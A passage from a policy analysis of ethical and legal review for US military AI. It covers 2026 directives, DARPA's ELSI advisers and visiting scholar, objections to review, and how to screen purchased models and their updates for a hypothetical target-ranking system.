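President Trump went further in June, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review of it every year. The memorandum also rescinded an earlier presidential memorandum on AI in national security and the associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the result as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

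That summary is fair, but Trump's memorandum still holds commanders accountable and requires testing. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These aims overlap with the 2020 principles of reliability and governability, but the memorandum has no equivalent of traceability.

The new directive was due on September 3, 2026, but by early December there was apparently still no public report that the department had issued it. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest publicly known version, and its future is uncertain. Legal review of weapons seems more likely to continue, since neither 2026 document ends it and both assume that military AI will be used lawfully.

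Congress may write some of the rules into law, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported one step toward doing so. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defense bill that would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. The bill also calls for human judgment but does not explain what that would involve.

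Meanwhile, the department is preparing for more autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the fall, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the plans for setting it up. In another memo, Hegseth seeks to reform the long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

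### Which reviews would cover the target-ranking system

The National Academies committee's screening would cover the target-ranking system because it applies to everything an agency funds. Whether the other reviews would cover it depends on what the system counts as.

Under the 2023 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system may point out possible targets to an operator and prioritize selected targets, as long as the operator decides what to attack. If the ranking software were part of such a weapon, the directive's rules on testing, human judgment and legal review would apply, but the senior reviews would not. If it were separate software that passed approved targets to many different weapons, it might not be a weapon system, and then the directive would not apply.

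Legal weapons review has a similar gap. Even if the lawyers examined the software, they would consider its normal or expected use, in which an officer reads the evidence and then decides. They would not have to consider the risk that approval becomes a formality. The directive also does not specify how much of the evidence an officer must read. An officer who approved ten targets as a batch would arguably still have selected each of them, so the system would still be classified as semi-autonomous.

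*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes closing this gap by counting the software that links the steps from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the present definitions over replacing them. A broader definition would not be enough if the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons stayed as it is, because an officer would still formally choose each target.

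The 2020 principles clearly cover the system, since they apply to all AI. The "reliable" principle would require the manager to define the system's uses and test it for them, and the "traceable" principle would require officers to understand how it works. But the project would not need anyone's approval on those grounds, and the principles' standing is now in doubt.

The gap matters more because the department is moving quickly to develop and adopt such software. Hegseth's January memo includes a project to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He also wants suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of public release. An annual review, as in the committee's example, could miss several versions of the target-ranking model. Trump's memorandum requires that no company be able to materially modify an AI system the military depends on without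 the government's knowledge and approval. The agency could repeat the screening each time it gives that approval.

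## What became of the proposal and the main objections to it

DARPA has since adopted several practices that resemble the National Academies committee's proposal, but it does not credit the 2014 report in its public accounts of them. Apparently, no one has published an evaluation of whether these practices work.

### What DARPA was already doing

Some of the practices are older than the report, and the National Academies committee listed DARPA's in its chapter on mechanisms. The agency had appointed a privacy ombudsman and asked its panel of outside privacy experts to advise program managers early in a project. It had also published principles on its website committing it to independent privacy reviews of its classified work, but had taken the page down by the time the report appeared.

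The closest precedent was an advisory committee for Living Foundries, a DARPA program in synthetic biology. Its members helped write the calls for proposals, read every proposal for possible concerns, followed the research and advised on how to release the results. They could speak to researchers directly, and DARPA encouraged them to discuss their work with anyone inside or outside the agency.

Living Foundries therefore already had a version of screening, assessment and monitoring. It had no set procedure for handling a serious problem, because DARPA expected each case to be different. The National Academies committee was partly proposing that a whole agency do what one DARPA program already did, so if DARPA's later practices resemble the report's recommendations, DARPA may only have been continuing its earlier ones.

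### The Notre Dame workshop

Soon after the report came out in 2014, the University of Notre Dame held a two-day workshop on how to put it into practice. Attendees included DARPA's deputy director, Steven Walker, and the study's director, Herbert Lin. According to InsideSources, the participants agreed that ethics should be considered early in weapons research, both to avoid another Total Information Awareness and to improve the research. They also recognized that predicting the ethical problems of even existing technologies is close to impossible.

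The article called the report DARPA's "plan", but it was non-binding outside advice. Walker's attendance shows interest but not commitment. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service still listed DARPA's handling of ethical, legal and social considerations among the issues Congress might want to examine.

### Ethics advisers in DARPA programs

DARPA did bring ethics advisers into several later programs. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) highlights three:

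- Safe Genes, which developed ways to control and reverse genome editing
- Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), which worked on quickly telling hostile people from others in cities
- In the Moment, which studies how to align an algorithm with the human decision-makers whom people trust

URSA is the closest of the three to the target-ranking system. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond who later worked at DARPA, describes how URSA's advisers influenced its design in *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* (Crootof, 2024). The advisers recommended making the system easier to understand and its interface less likely to bias the operator. The engineers considered this simply good engineering and changed the design to give operators more information and options.

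Crootof gave more detail in an interview, *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024). She had served on an advisory group, probably URSA's, without knowing that it was part of an experiment. DARPA had planned to use the group's advice in one track of the program, ignore it in another and compare the results. It dropped the comparison because the developers kept wanting to follow the advice. Crootof said that the program stayed on schedule, and that the developer who adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet every technical goal.

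This is encouraging but weak evidence. Without the second track, there was nothing to compare the results with, and a capable team may be both more open to advice and more likely to meet its goals. The account also comes from one of the advisers. The advice made the product better, so we can learn little from the case about how DARPA would respond to advice that would make a system less useful or stop it altogether.

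A newer program, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), makes ethics the subject of the research. It is developing benchmarks for how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military situations, but does not build such systems. In its call for proposals, DARPA promised that an ELSI group would advise the researchers throughout. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reported that Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales had won a contract for part of the work.

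ASIMOV could help answer how well a machine must perform before anyone uses it, a question that the National Academies committee left open. But DARPA treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the program, and a machine could follow that intent perfectly and still do wrong if the commander had judged badly. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes ASIMOV as a 24-month program. If the work began around the time of the university's announcement in January 2025, it should end in early 2027.

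### The visiting scholar

In 2023, DARPA began to treat ELSI as a concern of the whole agency. That May, it issued a request for information, *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (DARPA, 2023), on current research in fields such as autonomous systems and AI assurance. It then made Crootof its first ELSI Visiting Scholar, for 2024. DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins, called 2024 the "Year of ELSI" and wanted the agency's programs to give policy makers better information about new technologies. Without it, she said, they tend toward extreme answers such as a ban (DefenseScoop, *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI*, 2024).

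Crootof set up an assessment for every new program, of which there are about 50 a year, according to DARPA's *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024). While a program was still taking shape, its team met with an adviser, ideally an outside expert in the field. They first discussed issues that might be raised by the research itself, such as the rules on animal experiments. Then they assumed that the technology worked and asked who would use it, whom it might harm and how an enemy might respond. They wrote down recommendations, such as consulting DARPA's lawyers, holding a workshop with the people affected or changing how the program measured success.

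Crootof's process, like the National Academies committee's screening, covered every program and came early enough to change the research. Many of the questions were also the same. However, the committee wanted someone to sort proposals and send the worrying ones to a separate group, while Crootof's process centered on a conversation with the team that wanted the program.

None of this shows that DARPA was following the report. Crootof's article does not mention it, and she told Frazier and colleagues that she learned the term ELSI only shortly before applying for the job. DARPA's notes to a podcast episode about the new post trace the term to genome research. The report may still have had an unrecorded influence, since DARPA had paid for it and sent a senior official to discuss it.

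Few of the people at DARPA who read the National Academies report in 2014 would still have been there a decade later. DARPA estimates that a quarter of its program managers leave each year, according to the Congressional Research Service. At that rate, if departures were random, about 6 percent of the managers from 2014 would have remained in 2024.

Some form of the effort seems to have survived into 2026. Crootof expected a successor in January 2025, and the University of Richmond School of Law's web page *Rebecca Crootof* now lists her DARPA title as emeritus. Stephen Winchell, a former chief engineer of the Pentagon's Project Maven, became DARPA's director in May 2025 (DARPA, 2025). On its web page *Structured for innovation*, which was online in July 2026, DARPA still credits "our ELSI Visiting Scholar" with supporting program managers but does not name anyone. It is unclear whether every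 new program still receives an assessment.

### Objection: the process is voluntary

The National Academies committee addressed its recommendations to "interested" agencies, meaning those that want to deal with the ethical issues in their research. Agencies that don't can ignore the recommendations, and they probably need the review most. Even a willing agency may lose interest when its leaders change. Tompkins championed the visiting scholar's work at DARPA, but the committee's proposal would not have required her successor to keep it.

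The committee kept the process light because it feared that heavy requirements would turn into paperwork. Crootof shared that fear, and said her work would have failed if staff came to think that ELSI meant having one conversation and filling out a worksheet. URSA's developers took the advice voluntarily, which also gives the committee's approach some support.

The National Academies committee observed that formal, binding processes generally arise when critics do not trust policy makers to consider their interests. This describes DARPA's critics in 2003 well, and Congress imposed binding limits on Total Information Awareness. By the committee's reasoning, a voluntary process may not be enough for the most controversial military research.

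The committee's chapter also contains evidence that a compulsory process can be worthwhile. The committee noted that an agency forced into a process by law may eventually come to believe in it, and cited a 1979 book that reported hopeful signs of this in the Army Corps of Engineers, which had to prepare environmental impact statements. It also described how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs, which companies cannot sell without approval. A review cost about $1 million, or roughly 0.1 percent of what a company invested in an approved drug, and the committee thought the FDA's advice probably improved the research.

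The committee considered drug review a possible starting point for some kinds of military research. The comparison fits a nearly finished system better than early research, because a drug under review has a stated use and trial results.

Congress could make review compulsory but light by requiring an agency to screen every project and record its reasons, while leaving the decision to the agency. A new director could not then quietly drop the process. A reluctant agency might still do it badly, but inspectors could at least check the records.

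### Objection: rivals will not wait

Another objection is that ethical review slows down a country whose rivals skip it. The National Academies committee answered this and several related arguments, which it said people often use to cut off discussion. The table summarizes them.

| Argument | The committee's reply |
|---|---|
| Enemies are unethical, so ethics should not restrict the weapons used against them. | US law and treaties bind US forces however their enemies behave. The real question is how, and under what circumstances, to limit them. |
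| Rivals will pursue every useful technology, so the United States must too. | A technology that might help is very different from one that has proved it does. An agency can explore first and decide on a large investment later. |
| Nobody can know what a technology means without working on it. | There are many choices between stopping work and working without limits. |
| Ethical review slows innovation too much. | Sometimes it does, but so do other parts of military buying, and a small delay may prevent a crisis later. |
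| Defensive work is justified and offensive work is suspect. | The two are hard to separate. A missile shield can encourage its owner to attack first. |

The committee granted that each argument is sometimes partly true. Its reply about rivals is weaker for AI now than it was in 2014, because the military already relies on AI software such as the Maven Smart System. The reply still applies to new uses that nobody has shown to work. For example, the manager in the target-ranking case could pay for tests on old surveillance reports without promising to field the system.

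The reply to the objection about delay is convincing for research. If each of DARPA's 50 or so new programs took a week of an adviser's time, the agency would need about one full-time adviser. Ethical objections can even speed up a process. The National Academies committee recalled that in the late 1980s AIDS groups argued, on ethical grounds, that the FDA was taking too long to approve promising drugs. The FDA responded by approving certain drugs based on a balance of risks and benefits instead of its usual standard.

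In their 2026 memos, Secretary Hegseth and President Trump nevertheless treat delay as the greater danger, a view that has some support in the National Academies report. The committee acknowledged that even a brief technological lead can help US forces carry out missions with fewer casualties, especially if the technology surprises the enemy. But it also noted that the first country to use a weapon often sets the precedent for others. Since rivals can copy the technology quickly, US troops may soon face the same weapon, used under whatever rules the United States established.

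The argument from rivals is also too general, because it would justify skipping any check, including the tests that show whether a weapon works. A more useful question is how many days a particular check takes and what mistakes it is likely to catch. By that standard, a conversation at the start of a two-year program is easy to justify, but a month-long review of every software update might not be.

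### Objection: the military now buys finished models

The National Academies committee's review process starts when someone applies for research funding. A company that sells the military a general AI model has usually done the research already, for other customers and with funding from other sources. The committee recognized this problem, writing that when private companies develop a technology, there are "few opportunities" to address or even describe the ethical issues before the military adopts it. One of its examples was data mining, which companies first developed to analyze commercial data. But its recommendations to agencies concern the research they support, and it did not develop a version of the process for purchases.

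An agency that pays for research can influence the design, as URSA's advisers did. The buyer of a general model can choose another product or negotiate the contract, but has little say over how the supplier trains the model. The supplier may also want a say over how the military uses it.

In 2026, the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over limits on military use. Hegseth's January memo had already set out the department's general position, which is to avoid models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses.

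There is a good case for that position. Voters can replace a government but not a supplier, and a commander cannot safely depend on software that a company might withhold during a war. But the National Academies committee treated the law as only a starting point for ethics. If lawfulness is the only limit on a model's use, most of the committee's questions go unasked. A company's terms of use are a poor substitute for public review, although for a secret project they may be one of the few outside checks.

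The committee's process could have helped with such a dispute mainly by exposing it sooner. Before a purchase, a screener could ask which uses the supplier forbids and whether the military plans any of them. Walking away is much easier at that stage than after thousands of people rely on the model. The review could not have decided who was right, because the framework has no method for settling such conflicts.

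Screening could be part of purchasing if it covered each use of a model as well as the model itself. The FDA approves a drug for a proposed use, but doctors may prescribe it for others, and the National Academies committee thought that military reviewers would often have to consider uses beyond the proposed one too. A general model has far too many possible uses to review at the time of sale, but an office that wants to use it for something new could fill out a short form. A request to use it for scheduling truck repairs would pass at once, while a request to use it for ranking targets would go to assessment.

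The supplier could answer the same question about ethical, legal and societal issues that the National Academies committee wanted to put to researchers. The Defense Department's buyers would also need some training. The committee suggested teaching research staff about these issues at the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the buyers and could teach them about the issues as well.

Updates are harder to review because of Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models. A committee could not study every version that quickly, but software could do the first check. For example, the military could keep 500 old surveillance reports for which analysts have established the right answers, and have each new version rank the possible targets in them. If the current version put one protected site, such as a hospital, among its top 50 targets and the new version put three there, someone would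 have to find out why before officers received the new version. If the rankings were no worse, the update could go ahead the same day.

Such a check would catch a model that had become worse at familiar cases. It could miss problems in a new kind of war, so the military would have to keep adding recent reports to the set.
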